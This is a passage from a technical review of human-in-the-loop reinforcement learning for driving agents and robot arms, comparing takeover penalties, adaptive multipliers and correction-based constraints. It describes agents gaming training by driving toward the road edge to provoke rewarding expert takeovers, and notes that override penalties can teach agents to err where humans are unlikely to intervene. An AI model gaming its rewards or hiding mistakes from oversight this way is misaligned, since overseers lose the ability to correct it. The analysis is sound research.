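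## Agents that learn to rely on being rescued

Peng and colleagues had to limit takeovers because, without a limit, their driving agent learned to steer straight for the edge of the road. This earned a high reward during training because the expert program took over each time and drove well, and the learning algorithm credited the agent with the expert's reward. When the agent drove alone, it consistently went off the road.

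An agent can learn to rely on being rescued without any representation of the expert. In its training data, good driving and high reward follow states where the car is about to leave the road, so the critic gives those states a high value.

### When a rescue pays

Suppose a route takes 100 steps and an expert earns 90 points on it. A learner who tries to drive earns 60 points, with the expert in control for 20 of the steps. A learner who proposes a terrible action at every step gets the expert to drive the whole way. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each step under the expert's control, the two approaches are worth

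$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{trying to drive:}\quad & 60 - 20\lambda,\\
\text{provoking takeovers:}\quad & 90 - 100\lambda .
\end{aligned}
$$

Provoking takeovers earns the agent more reward than trying to drive as long as the penalty is below 30/80, or 0.375. At a penalty of 0.5, trying to drive earns 50 and provoking takeovers earns 40.

The penalty can also be too high. Above 3, trying to drive has negative value, so the learner does best to stay parked, unless the expert also takes over when the car is parked. The usable range in this example is therefore 0.375 to 3.

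The range of penalties that work depends on the learner's skill. A better driver, who earns 85 points with 5 takeover steps, needs a penalty of only about 0.05. For a beginner who earns 50 points with 60 takeover steps, no penalty works. The penalty would have to exceed 1 to make provoking takeovers worse than trying, but at 0.83 parking becomes better than trying. Something else has to get a beginner moving, and the obvious candidate is copying the expert's driving.

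### Expert Guided Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues' Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) combines a penalty for takeovers with learning from the expert's actions. Under the fixed rule described earlier, the expert program takes over whenever the probability $\mathcal{E}(a \mid s)$ that it would have chosen the agent's action $a$ is below a threshold $\eta$. EGPO uses the step cost, so it penalizes a long takeover more than a short one.

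They prove that this switch limits danger during training. If the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\Bigr),$$

where $K$ measures how large a set of actions the expert lets through. The bound is loose. With a discount of 0.99, a threshold of 0.05 and $K = 1$, it comes to $12{,}000\,\epsilon$. Their expert crashed 1.26 times per test episode of at most 1,500 steps, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.0008 and the bound allows about ten unsafe steps. In the experiments, crashes during training were close to zero. The theorem also covers only the mixed policy of agent and expert, and an agent that relies on rescue is perfectly safe by that measure.

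The agent learns with Soft Actor-Critic and has two critics. One estimates future reward, $Q$, and the other estimates the discounted number of future interventions, $Q^C$. The policy favours actions with a high value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,Q^C(s,a),$$

plus the usual bonus for randomness. For this to discourage reliance, the intervention critic has to attach the cost to the action the agent proposed, since the executed action was the expert's and did nothing wrong.

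On takeover steps, the reward critic has a further term to minimise:

$$\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{E}}[Q(s,a)]\bigr), \qquad \beta = 3 .$$

The Conservative Q-Learning term favours the expert's actions, which gives an agent early in training a direction to move in, whereas the penalty alone would favour staying parked.

The multiplier $\lambda$ enforces a budget of 20 interventions per episode. The stated constraint discounts the interventions, but the controller that sets the multiplier uses the plain count, so the limit targeted in training was much stricter than the one in the formula. If the expert intervenes at a constant rate, a discounted budget of 20 allows it to control one step in five, while a plain budget of 20 allows it one step in fifty in a 1,000-step episode.

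The PID rule sets the multiplier, with a proportional gain of 5, an integral gain of 0.01 and a derivative gain of 0.1. When interventions run ten steps over budget, the proportional term immediately adds 50 to the multiplier, while the integral term needs 500 iterations at that level to add as much. The penalty therefore depends mostly on the current excess.

Peng and colleagues describe the ordinary multiplier update as a form of integral control, but after presenting their formula they say that it reduces to the proportional term. The first description is correct, because the ordinary multiplier is a running sum.

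### What the driving experiments found

MetaDrive, the driving simulator in these experiments, can generate any number of road layouts with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. Peng and colleagues used 100 scenes for training and another 50 for testing, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Each agent trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. The reward was based on progress along the route, plus 20 points for arriving. In the tests, the agent drove without the expert.

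The EGPO agents reached their destination in 85 per cent of test episodes, compared with 86 per cent for the expert, and crashed less than half as often as the expert. Soft Actor-Critic with a PID multiplier on crashes, but no expert, reached 65 per cent. Conservative Q-Learning on 250,000 recorded steps of the expert's driving reached 72 per cent. The comparison with methods that had no expert somewhat favours EGPO, because its 200,000 steps don't include the expert's own long training, which used very large batches and hand-tuned rewards.

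Peng and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Test success | Crashes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85% ± 5 | 0.56 |
| No conservative term | 80% ± 8 | 0.43 |
| No task reward | 79% ± 6 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiplier instead of PID | 67% ± 10 | 0.59 |
| Takeovers triggered by distance rules | 57% ± 9 | 0.91 |
| No limit on takeovers | 0% ± 0 | 1.00 |

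The last row is the best evidence that reliance on rescue is a real problem. Agents trained without the limit failed with all five seeds, with an average return of 38, compared with 388 for the full method. The conservative term was apparently still lowering the value of the actions that triggered takeovers, but that wasn't enough to prevent the agents from relying on rescue.

Using the ordinary multiplier instead of PID control also made training highly unstable and lowered success by 18 points, much more than the spread between seeds. The differences in the second and third rows are small enough to be due to chance.

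The agent succeeded 79 per cent of the time without any task reward, which is surprisingly high. Peng and colleagues say that the interventions were then the only supervision, although the conservative term would still have pulled the agent toward the expert's actions. Either way, the agent learned most of what it needed from the expert rather than from the reward.

Under the distance rules, the expert took over when the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. These rules did worse than the probability threshold, probably because simple rules miss many kinds of danger. Raising the threshold above 0.05 also reduced performance, since it left the agent less freedom to explore. At a threshold of 1 the expert drives all the time, so no policy can meet the budget, and the multiplier grows until it ruins the training. Weaker experts, which succeeded in 60 or 30 per cent of episodes,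 led to more crashes in training and lower returns afterwards.

### A small trial with a person

Peng and colleagues also ran EGPO with a human supervisor, who took over by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel. After 15,000 steps, or about 50 minutes of driving, the agent succeeded in 90 per cent of test episodes. Soft Actor-Critic with a PID multiplier needed 185,000 steps to reach 94 per cent. An agent trained only to copy 15,000 steps of the person's driving never succeeded.

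The trial used a single map, so it doesn't show whether the agent could drive on other roads. The reported spread of ±0.300 is what a 90 per cent success rate gives when each episode scores 1 or 0. It measures variation between episodes of one trained agent and doesn't show whether a second training run or a second supervisor would give the same result.

### Removing the reward

Li and colleagues went further with Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), in which a person supervises from the start and the agent receives no task reward. In place of reward, the agent learns a proxy value. On takeover steps, training raises the proxy value of the human's action and lowers that of the action the human rejected. Ordinary Q-learning updates, without the reward term, then spread these values to earlier steps.

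Removing the reward doesn't remove the incentive to be rescued. The human's actions during a takeover have high proxy values, and the updates pass these back to whatever came before, including the mistake that caused the takeover. Li and colleagues therefore keep an intervention critic, $Q^{\text{int}}$, and train the policy to maximise

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a).$$

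The middle term rewards randomness. The intervention critic has a fixed weight of 1, with no budget or multiplier. The critic estimates future cosine costs, which apply only on the first step of each takeover.

Penalizing only the first step of a takeover lets a learner avoid further penalties by keeping the human in control. In the example above, provoking one unbroken takeover would incur a single penalty and be worth $90-\lambda$, while trying to drive and needing five corrections would incur five and be worth $60-5\lambda$. Raising the penalty therefore makes provocation more attractive. The penalty works if the human keeps handing back control. If they do so every ten steps, the provoking learner incurs ten penalties and does worse than the other once the penalty exceeds 6. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues' agent did so much worse when the instructor took over less often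 and drove for longer.

Li and colleagues ran the main experiment three times, with 30,000 training steps, or about 50 minutes, per run. The human was in control for an average of 8,316 steps, about 28 per cent, and the share fell as the agent improved. On 50 new scenes, the agents succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the human. There were about 30 safety violations during training. Soft Actor-Critic with a penalty for crashes reached 82 per cent, but only after a million steps and about 2,770 violations. HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression, which copy human corrections, reached 4 and 64 per cent respectively, in one run each.

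Without the intervention critic, the agent again drove straight toward the road's edge and never reached its destination. This result comes from a single run, but it is consistent with EGPO's five runs.

Li and colleagues also trained an agent in CARLA, another driving simulator, from a top-down camera view. After 8,000 steps it succeeded in 35 per cent of episodes in an unfamiliar town. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had the same success rate after 500,000 steps, with about seven times as many safety violations.

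Li and colleagues found that their agents drove too cautiously and gave way more than necessary at junctions. They attribute this to the supervisor, who usually got the car out of trouble by slowing down. An agent that learns mostly from rescues gets an unrepresentative sample of good driving.

Their bound on unsafe steps during training mistakenly squares the human's error rate in one term, which doesn't follow from the previous line of the proof. If the human makes an unsafe move once in a thousand steps and misses an unsafe proposal equally often, then with a discount of 0.99 and $K = 1$ the printed bound is about 0.2, while the corrected bound is about 10.

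### Adding courtesy to other drivers

HAIM-DRL, by Huang and colleagues, keeps HACO's proxy value and intervention critic and adds a third critic that estimates how much the agent disturbs the traffic behind it. A standard car-following model predicts how the agent's action will change the speed of the cars behind it, and the agent receives a penalty when it accelerates or brakes sharply. The designer sets each critic's weight by hand.

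The disturbance cost has the wrong sign as printed. If the following cars slow by one metre per second, the formula gives a cost of about −1.7, which would reward the agent for slowing them down. The results suggest that the program doesn't do this, because sharp manoeuvres were less common with the cost than without it.

The agents succeeded in 85 per cent of test episodes after 30,000 steps, of which the human drove 7,759. In Huang and colleagues' own runs of HACO, the human drove 8,369 steps and the agents succeeded 83 per cent of the time. With three runs of each method and a spread of about 460 steps, the reduction in human steps could be due to chance. Removing the disturbance cost left the success rate at 85 per cent, so the cost seems to affect how the agents drive more than whether they succeed.

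Without the intervention critic, success fell to 2 per cent in one run. The return and crash rate from that run nearly match those Li and colleagues reported, which is another reason to doubt that the two papers are independent.

A follow-up from the same group, *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024), deals with supervisors who drive badly. It keeps the proxy value and the term that discourages takeovers, but adds a conventional traffic model that can also supply the rescuing action. During a takeover, the car executes either the human's action or the traffic model's, whichever has the higher estimated value. The aim is an agent that drives at least as well as the traffic model even when its supervisor is tired or distracted.

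### An adaptive multiplier or a fixed weight

EGPO, with an adaptive multiplier, and HACO, with a fixed weight, reached nearly the same success rate, 85 and 83 per cent. This is weak evidence about which kind of penalty is better, because the methods also differ in the supervisor, the reward, the unweighted penalty for a takeover and the length of training. Neither paper tests both kinds in one method. EGPO's experiments compare two adaptive multipliers with each other and with no penalty, and HACO's compare a fixed weight with no penalty. Training EGPO agents with the same expert and a range of fixed penalties would answer the question with fairly little effort, because it needs no human participants.

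The penalty needed to prevent reliance falls as the agent learns, from more than 1 for the beginner in the example to 0.05 for the good driver. In theory, this gives an adaptive multiplier an advantage that it lacks for a copilot, because a multiplier that follows the number of takeovers will tend to start high and come down. A fixed penalty has to suit every stage, and one heavy enough for the start may keep the agent parked.

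Another weakness of HACO's fixed weight is that its effect depends on the scale of the proxy values, which have no natural units and whose growth the conservative term does not limit. If proxy values double during training while takeover costs stay the same, the penalty is effectively half as large. A weight that works for one supervisor or simulator may therefore be too small for another.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this fragility. It retested HACO in MetaDrive with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. The human had to drive 48 per cent of the steps, and the agent succeeded in only 14 per cent of test episodes. This was a single run, but all three of HACO's authors worked on the paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. The paper found that the conservative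 term reinforced extreme human actions without limit, and a keyboard probably produces more of those than a wheel.

A fixed weight is still the easier choice when the supervisor is a person. It can't oscillate, and it doesn't require estimating the intervention rate, an estimate that is still very noisy after an hour of driving. EGPO's human trial shows that an adaptive multiplier can work with a person, but the trial was a single run on one map.

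A budget can also leave some reliance in place. While takeovers are below 20 steps per episode, the multiplier can fall to zero, which removes the penalty for using the expert. The agent can then keep using the expert at the few moments when help improves its return the most, which are the moments it will handle worst alone. A fixed penalty also allows reliance wherever help adds more to the return than the penalty subtracts. EGPO's agents did almost as well alone as their expert did, so they probably didn't rely on it much. Establishing this requires a test without the expert, because agents with a low takeover count during training may still rely on help.

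### Later methods drop the penalty

Later methods from the group that developed EGPO and HACO mostly dropped the penalty for takeovers. Peng, Mo and colleagues began with a reward of +1 for every step under human control, which seemed natural because the agent was meant to learn from the human's actions. They couldn't give −1 to the agent's rejected actions in the same way, because those were never executed and their consequences were unknown. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would always drive, and further human effort did not correct this.

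Their method, Proxy Value Propagation, first presented in 2023, sets the values directly. On takeover steps, training pulls the value of the human's action toward +1 and that of the rejected action toward −1. It uses no intervention critic, multiplier or task reward. Since a rejected action is worth −1 in the state where the human rejected it, the agent gains nothing by proposing it again. The agent may still have some incentive to provoke takeovers, because actions that lead into one can inherit value from the human's action there. Fixing the values at ±1 also prevents the unlimited growth that was a problem in HACO.

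With the keyboard, this method succeeded in 86 per cent of test episodes after 40,000 training steps, 37 per cent of which were under human control. This success rate is for the best version of each agent saved during training, which overstates the performance of every method in the comparison. Adding the task reward didn't help, with 76 per cent success in a single run. Storing human and agent steps separately and learning equally from both made training more stable. Without this, the agent could forget skills such as pulling away from a standstill as takeovers became rare.

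*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* adapts the method to real robots and adds a term that makes the agent imitate the human's actions directly. Within 15 minutes of training, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned to follow a person, or to move forward and stop when someone stepped in front of them. The simulated tests still use EGPO's switch, with a threshold of 0.05, in place of a human.

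In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use the intervention critic in a new way, to decide when the agent asks for help. They train it toward −1 for the human's action and toward +1 for an agent's action that differs too much from it, so a high value means that a human would probably step in. The agent asks when the value passes a threshold. As the agent's actions come to match the human's, the values fall and the agent asks less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. The human supervises closely only for the first few episodes, and then responds to requests.

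The same three researchers tried to get more training data from each takeover in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025). The system predicts where the car will go if the agent repeats its current action, and shows this path to the human. If the human intervenes, training treats their action as better than the agent's in the current state and in the next several predicted states. The agent learns about dangerous places without visiting them. Predicting too far ahead makes the training data less reliable, because a swerve that is correct now may be wrong two seconds later.

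These last two methods train the agent to imitate the human instead of maximising a return, so a rescue brings it no reward and needs no penalty. But the designer can no longer specify how much task performance to give up to avoid one takeover. The agent also depends more on the human being right, and the *Q-OIL* experiment showed how often people's corrections are wrong. *BEE* (2026) describes SiLRI, another group's method, which uses both return and imitation and balances them with a separate Lagrange multiplier in each state.

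## Constraints that vary with the reliability of human corrections

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced SiLRI in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* because even expert operators make mistakes, and make more of them in some situations than in others. The method limits how far the robot's action may be from the action a human would probably take, but not how often a human overrides the robot. The tolerance differs from state to state, so the robot has to stay close to human corrections where they are consistent but may follow its own critic where they vary widely.

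This reduces overrides only indirectly. The robot earns 10 points for completing the task and loses 0.05 at every other step, so an override carries no penalty of its own. Overrides become rarer only if the robot learns faster and leaves the operator less to correct. A user cannot set a limit, such as 50 overrides per episode.

### Corrections without a constraint

SiLRI builds on HIL-SERL, a method for training robot arms that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A person watches the robot learn and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to fail. HIL-SERL stores demonstrations and corrections in one memory and all experience from training in another, and draws half of each training batch from each. Corrections therefore influence training much more than their number would suggest. However,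 the policy is trained to maximize the critic's estimates, and no constraint keeps it close to the corrections.

After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on most tasks, such as inserting a memory card or assembling a shelf, robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in every test. Robots trained to imitate a similar amount of human data succeeded about 50 per cent of the time on average. The operator intervened often at first and less as the robot improved. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly using long interventions that lead the robot all the way to success, because the critic then overestimates future reward and training can become unstable.

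This approach is weakest at the start of training, when the critic has had too few successes to learn from for its estimates to be very useful. Imitating the teacher works better at that stage, but later it makes the robot repeat the teacher's mistakes.

### How SiLRI sets the tolerance

SiLRI combines the two as follows:

1. The operator demonstrates the task 20 times. From these demonstrations, and later from corrections too, a network learns to predict the average human action $\beta(s)$ in each state and its standard deviation, assuming that human actions follow a bell curve.
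2. The standard deviation sets the tolerance. If $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action and $\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation averaged over the six dimensions of arm movement, the constraint is

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s)\rVert^2 \le 6\,\sigma(s) + 0.1 \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

3. A second network outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. Training raises the multiplier where the robot exceeds the tolerance and lowers it elsewhere, which is the usual update applied state by state.
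4. The policy learns to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Bigl[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

A high multiplier makes the robot imitate the human, and a multiplier of zero leaves it to the critic.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a decorative knot and hang it on a hook. People's movements vary little when they reach for the knot, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and more at the hook, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In both states, the critic's estimate is highest for an action at a distance of 1 from the human average and falls with the square of the distance from that action. The robot moves a distance $x$ from the human average toward that action, choosing $x$ to minimise $(1-x)^2 + \lambda x^2$, which gives $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

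| | Reaching for the knot | At the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Limit on squared distance | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Limit on distance | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| Multiplier after training | 0.58 | 0 |
| Robot's distance from the human average | 0.63 | 1 |

While reaching for the knot, the robot has to compromise. At the hook it does what the critic prefers.

The human actions at the hook are six times as spread out, but the limit on distance only about doubles because the training rule compares the squared distance with the unsquared standard deviation. Even if people agreed perfectly, the robot's action could be 0.32 away from theirs. The theoretical derivation squares the standard deviation, which would make the distance limit proportional to the standard deviation.

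That derivation also has a gap. It tries to show that a limit on how much the robot's and the human's action distributions may differ implies the limit on distance, but its last step invalidly replaces an upper bound with a smaller number. The converse does hold, so a robot that respects the derived distance limit also respects the original limit on the distributions, which is what a designer would want to know.

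Estimating the standard deviation is harder, because people hardly ever act twice in the same state. The network has to infer the standard deviation from human actions in similar states, and it extrapolates in states that only the robot visits. Zhao and colleagues train this network only when 50 new human actions have arrived, because the estimated standard deviation can shrink to almost zero with more frequent training. The tolerance therefore depends on the training schedule as well as on how consistent people are.

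### Tests on real robots

Zhao and colleagues trained two robot arms on eight tasks for 40 to 65 minutes each. For four of the tasks, they tested the trained policies in 15 trials under normal conditions and 15 in which someone moved the object during the attempt. ConRFT, one of the comparison methods, combines reinforcement learning with imitation, which is given a fixed weight. The table gives percentage success rates, first under normal conditions and then with disturbances.

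| Method | Close a bin | Push a block | Hang a knot | Pick up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93 / 7 | 53 / 27 | 53 / 27 | 87 / 27 |
| HIL-SERL | 93 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 47 / 27 |
| ConRFT | 100 / 47 | 47 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 87 / 60 |
| SiLRI | 100 / 93 | 67 / 47 | 100 / 53 | 87 / 80 |

One trial is worth about 7 points, so small differences mean little, but SiLRI has a large lead on the knot and the disturbed bin.

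In the headline result, SiLRI reached a 90 per cent success rate in at least 50 per cent less time than HIL-SERL, a saving of 18 minutes. When opening a cabinet, for example, SiLRI reached that rate after about 15 minutes, and HIL-SERL took about 20 minutes longer. This comparison is possible only on tasks where both methods reach 90 per cent, and closing the bin is the only one of the four tasks in the table where they do.

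Zhao and colleagues plot intervention rates but give no totals. In the first ten minutes, HG-DAgger, which uses only imitation learning, needed about as many interventions as the reinforcement learning methods, or fewer. Low rates are partly due to the operators, who followed a written procedure for intervening. They completed the first three to five episodes themselves. After that, they let the robot continue until time ran out even if it went badly off course, and stepped in early only once this had happened twice at the same place. After five failures in a row, they demonstrated the whole task again. One reason for the procedure was that correcting every minor mistake made the robots too reliant on help.

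Removing the imitation term delayed learning on the bin task by about 13 minutes. With a fixed multiplier of 0.5, learning was just as fast at first, but performance fell later as poor corrections accumulated. In SiLRI, the average multiplier rose above 1 early in training and then settled at around 0.3. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a single adjustable multiplier shared across states, which might have followed the same course. Their results support changing the weight on imitation during training but don't show that it must differ between states.

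*ReF-HIL* compares SiLRI with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks, with 60 trials of each trained policy. SiLRI succeeded in 55 per cent of trials at pushing a block, 37 per cent at unscrewing a cap and 10 per cent at fitting a gear, against 17, 2 and 7 per cent for HIL-SERL. Neither succeeded in any trial at inserting a plug or routing a cable. HG-DAgger, an imitation-learning method, beat both on all five tasks, with 87 per cent on the block and 77 per cent on the cap. *ReF-HIL* also proposes a competing method, and it doesn't measure variation between training runs. Its results support SiLRI's advantage over HIL-SERL on two tasks, but not an advantage over imitation learning.

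### A separate tolerance for each dimension

SiLRI uses one tolerance for the whole action. But a person plugging in a charger might always lift the robot's arm by the same amount and turn its wrist differently each time, so a tolerance averaged over both movements would be too loose for the lift and too tight for the turn. *BEE* therefore gives each dimension of the action its own tolerance.

The method starts from a large pretrained robot model, which proposes a short sequence of movements. A small policy learns to adjust the proposal. A separate correction model predicts how a human would correct it, with an average $\hat a_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of the $D$ dimensions. The policy's action $a$ must then satisfy

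$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le 0.3 .$$

If the robot has only two joints, and people's corrections to them have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, it may move the first joint up to 0.08 from the predicted correction, or the second up to 0.23. On the real robot, the standard deviation of people's corrections was also roughly three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent.

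The limit of 0.3 is fairly strict. If the predictions are right, a human's own corrections score 1 on average, because each squared deviation averages one $\sigma_i^2$. The robot therefore has to stay closer to the average correction than people usually do. A separate multiplier for each state enforces the limit. During training, the multipliers stayed near zero in some states and grew large in others, which a single multiplier couldn't do.

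The experiments compare BEE with RLT, which adjusts the same pretrained model but does not distinguish between reliable and unreliable corrections. Both methods trained for 90 episodes on each real task and 45 on the simulated one. The table gives the success rate and then the share of training steps under human control, in per cent.

| Task | Pretrained model | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90 | 58 / 22.5 | 100 / 12.2 |
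| Hang up a snack packet | 0 | 22 / 62.1 | 85 / 17.0 |
| Align a cloth | 37 | 73 / 85.3 | 90 / 65.3 |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28 | 77 / 26.2 | 90 / 27.4 |

On average, BEE succeeded 91 per cent of the time with humans in control for 31 per cent of training, while RLT succeeded 58 per cent of the time with humans in control for 49 per cent. Even with BEE, a person was in control for nearly two thirds of the steps on the cloth task. The success rates for the charger and cloth tasks cover only the final, most precise part of each task.

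When a single tolerance per state replaced the separate tolerances for each dimension, success stayed the same on the charger, where there was little room to improve, but fell sharply on the snack packet. This is better evidence for varying the tolerance than SiLRI's experiments provide, but only for varying it across dimensions, not across states.

SiLRI and HIL-SERL also did very badly here, with no successes on the two tasks they were tested on and humans in control for more than 90 per cent of training. These results are weak evidence about their constraints, because both methods had to learn long tasks from scratch in a few dozen episodes. The result for DAgger, which imitates corrections, is more informative about overrides. On the charger task, humans controlled only 7.8 per cent of steps, but DAgger's success rate dropped to 63 per cent, well below that of the pretrained model it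 started from. Intervention rates aren't strictly comparable between methods, but a low rate doesn't guarantee good performance.

### Why a network of multipliers is harder to steady

A network of multipliers can overshoot just as a single one can, and an update for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states. If state $s$ exceeds its limit by $v(s)$, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes the multiplier in another state $s'$ by about

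$$\alpha\, v(s)\,\nabla\lambda(s)\cdot\nabla\lambda(s'),$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the network's parameters. The last two factors measure how strongly the network links the two states.

Suppose state A exceeds its limit by 1 and the similar state B is below its limit by 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, separate multipliers would rise by 0.1 in A and fall by 0.01 in B. If the link between the states has strength 0.8 and each state's link with itself has strength 1, the multiplier in B instead rises by 0.07. The policy becomes too cautious in B, and later updates have to reverse the increase.

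The network can also forget, as Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent did. Training on the states the policy now visits can erase a multiplier that is still correct for a dangerous state the policy avoids.

SiLRI and BEE deal with instability mainly by training the multiplier network 100 times more slowly than the policy. Their constraint also makes the problem easier because they can calculate the robot's distance from the predicted human action directly, whereas a limit on future overrides requires a critic to estimate them. Squaring the distance also adds curvature, which dampens oscillations.

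*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, proposes a more thorough remedy called ALaM. Like Cheng and colleagues' method, it uses an augmented Lagrangian, so the price in state $s$ is

$$\max\{0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho F(s)\},$$

where $F(s)$ is the estimated future cost relative to the limit and $\rho$ is the weight of the quadratic penalty. The weight grows by 1 per cent whenever violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5.

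ALaM then trains the network by ordinary regression, using that same multiplier as the target. The first regression step moves the network in the same direction as the usual update, unless a target has been cut off at zero. The benefit comes from taking several steps toward a fixed target. In the example with states A and B, the first step pushes B's multiplier too high, but the next steps bring it back down toward B's own, lower target.

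In eight simulated safety tasks with five seeds each, ALaM was much steadier than an ordinary multiplier network and combined high reward with low cost. Replacing the regression with the usual update brought back some of the oscillation. The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent any function exactly, so it doesn't cover the deep networks in the experiments. None of the tasks involved human corrections. With them, the limit would also change whenever new data changed the estimate of what people do.

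### Handing the corrections to a learned agent

Even with a well-tuned constraint, a person must decide when to intervene and what to do. *UniIntervene++* gives most of this work to a second learning agent, the scheduler, which repeatedly chooses what controls the robot. The scheduler can keep the learning policy in control, steer the arm back toward a recorded demonstration, or run a program that carries out a task plan using estimated object positions. The human intervenes only for safety.

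The scheduler uses Q-learning. For each choice, it receives the task reward collected while the chosen controller runs, minus an amount that grows with the time taken. It also receives a fixed penalty for choosing either of the two automated helpers. Human takeovers have no separate penalty, so the scheduler has a direct incentive to use the automated helpers less, but not the human.

If a helper works well early on, the scheduler might keep choosing it and never detect that the policy has improved. The scheduler therefore has to leave the policy in control for a set period from time to time. These periods get longer when the policy keeps up with the demonstration and shorter when it strays too far or becomes unsafe.

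On five real tasks, the method achieved the following averages. AutoSERL and UniIntervene are earlier methods that also automate corrections.

| Method | Success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The longest task, moving a ring, took 131 minutes of training. The human was in control for 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. With HIL-SERL, the human was in control for 39 per cent of the steps, which would be about 51 minutes of the same training time.

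Counting automated corrections, the robot still received help for 56 per cent of training steps, slightly more than the share that humans controlled under HIL-SERL. That share fell over time. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate without help rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

The measure of human effort excludes preparing the task program and standing by in case of danger. Without the program, success on the two tasks tested was zero, and without the demonstration-based helper it was about 50 per cent. A scheduler that chose between the controllers at random with fixed probabilities reached 75 and 80 per cent, compared with 88 and 85 per cent for the learned scheduler, so most of the reduction in human effort probably comes from good automated helpers and less from learning when to use them.

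### When scattered corrections are all good

SiLRI and BEE treat variation in human corrections as a sign of unreliability, but corrections may also vary because there are several good ways to do a task. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2025) calls a task multimodal when the good actions in some state form at least two separate groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

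Zhao and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. They fitted a bell curve to 20 demonstrations of hanging the knot and found more variation in the states that required precision. Operators struggled at the hook, so unreliability is plausible there, but Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether unusual actions led to worse results than typical ones.

The objection is less serious for SiLRI than it might seem. Suppose half of all corrections go left, at −0.5, and half go right, at 0.5, while the other five dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.05. The bell curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first dimension, so $\sigma$ is 0.125 and the limit on squared distance is 0.85. Both routes are well within that limit, at a squared distance of 0.25 from the average. Loosening the constraint is the right response whether people are unreliable or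 have two good options. Early in training, however, the multiplier is still high and pulls the robot toward the average, straight at the obstacle.

The problem can be worse with BEE, because it measures distance in standard deviations. Each route is exactly one standard deviation from the average, so every dimension in which the routes differ adds $1/D$ to each route's score. If they differ in more than 30 per cent of the dimensions, both exceed the limit of 0.3, and the robot is allowed to take the average but neither of the good routes. However, the correction model receives the pretrained model's proposal, which should help because the proposal may already go to one side. Removing this input made the results on the snack packet much worse.

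Other methods drop the assumption of a single bell curve. Li and colleagues treat each correction as evidence about a set of acceptable actions, and train a policy that can represent several separate groups of actions. *ReF-HIL* learns a score that is high near actions people have taken, and lets the robot choose any action that scores at least 90 per cent as high as a reference action. The permitted region can have several parts, but less popular solutions may still fall outside it. If 60 per cent of people go left and 40 per cent go right, and the reference action is to go left, going right scores about 67 per cent as high, which is below the threshold.

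Within the permitted region, *ReF-HIL* doesn't push the robot to imitate anyone. In one run of each version on the cable task, adding such a push cut success after 70 minutes from 90 to 45 per cent and raised the share of steps under human control from 0 to 11 per cent. This suggests that even a mild push to imitate the human can hold a robot back once it has learned the basics.

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SiLRI, avoid estimating how consistent people are. If going left and going right both lead to success, their critic predicts good returns for both, so it doesn't matter if people disagree about which to choose.

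Supervisors can also agree on the wrong correction. If they nearly always respond to trouble by slowing down, as HACO's driving supervisors tended to, SiLRI would treat the consistent braking as reliable and tighten the constraint around it.

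## What a penalty teaches an agent about being overridden

A penalty for being overridden applies to the override rather than to the mistake that led to it. An agent can therefore avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes, or by making just as many in situations where a human is unlikely to step in. Both raise its return, so training reinforces both. In the second case, the agent also receives fewer of the corrections it could learn from.

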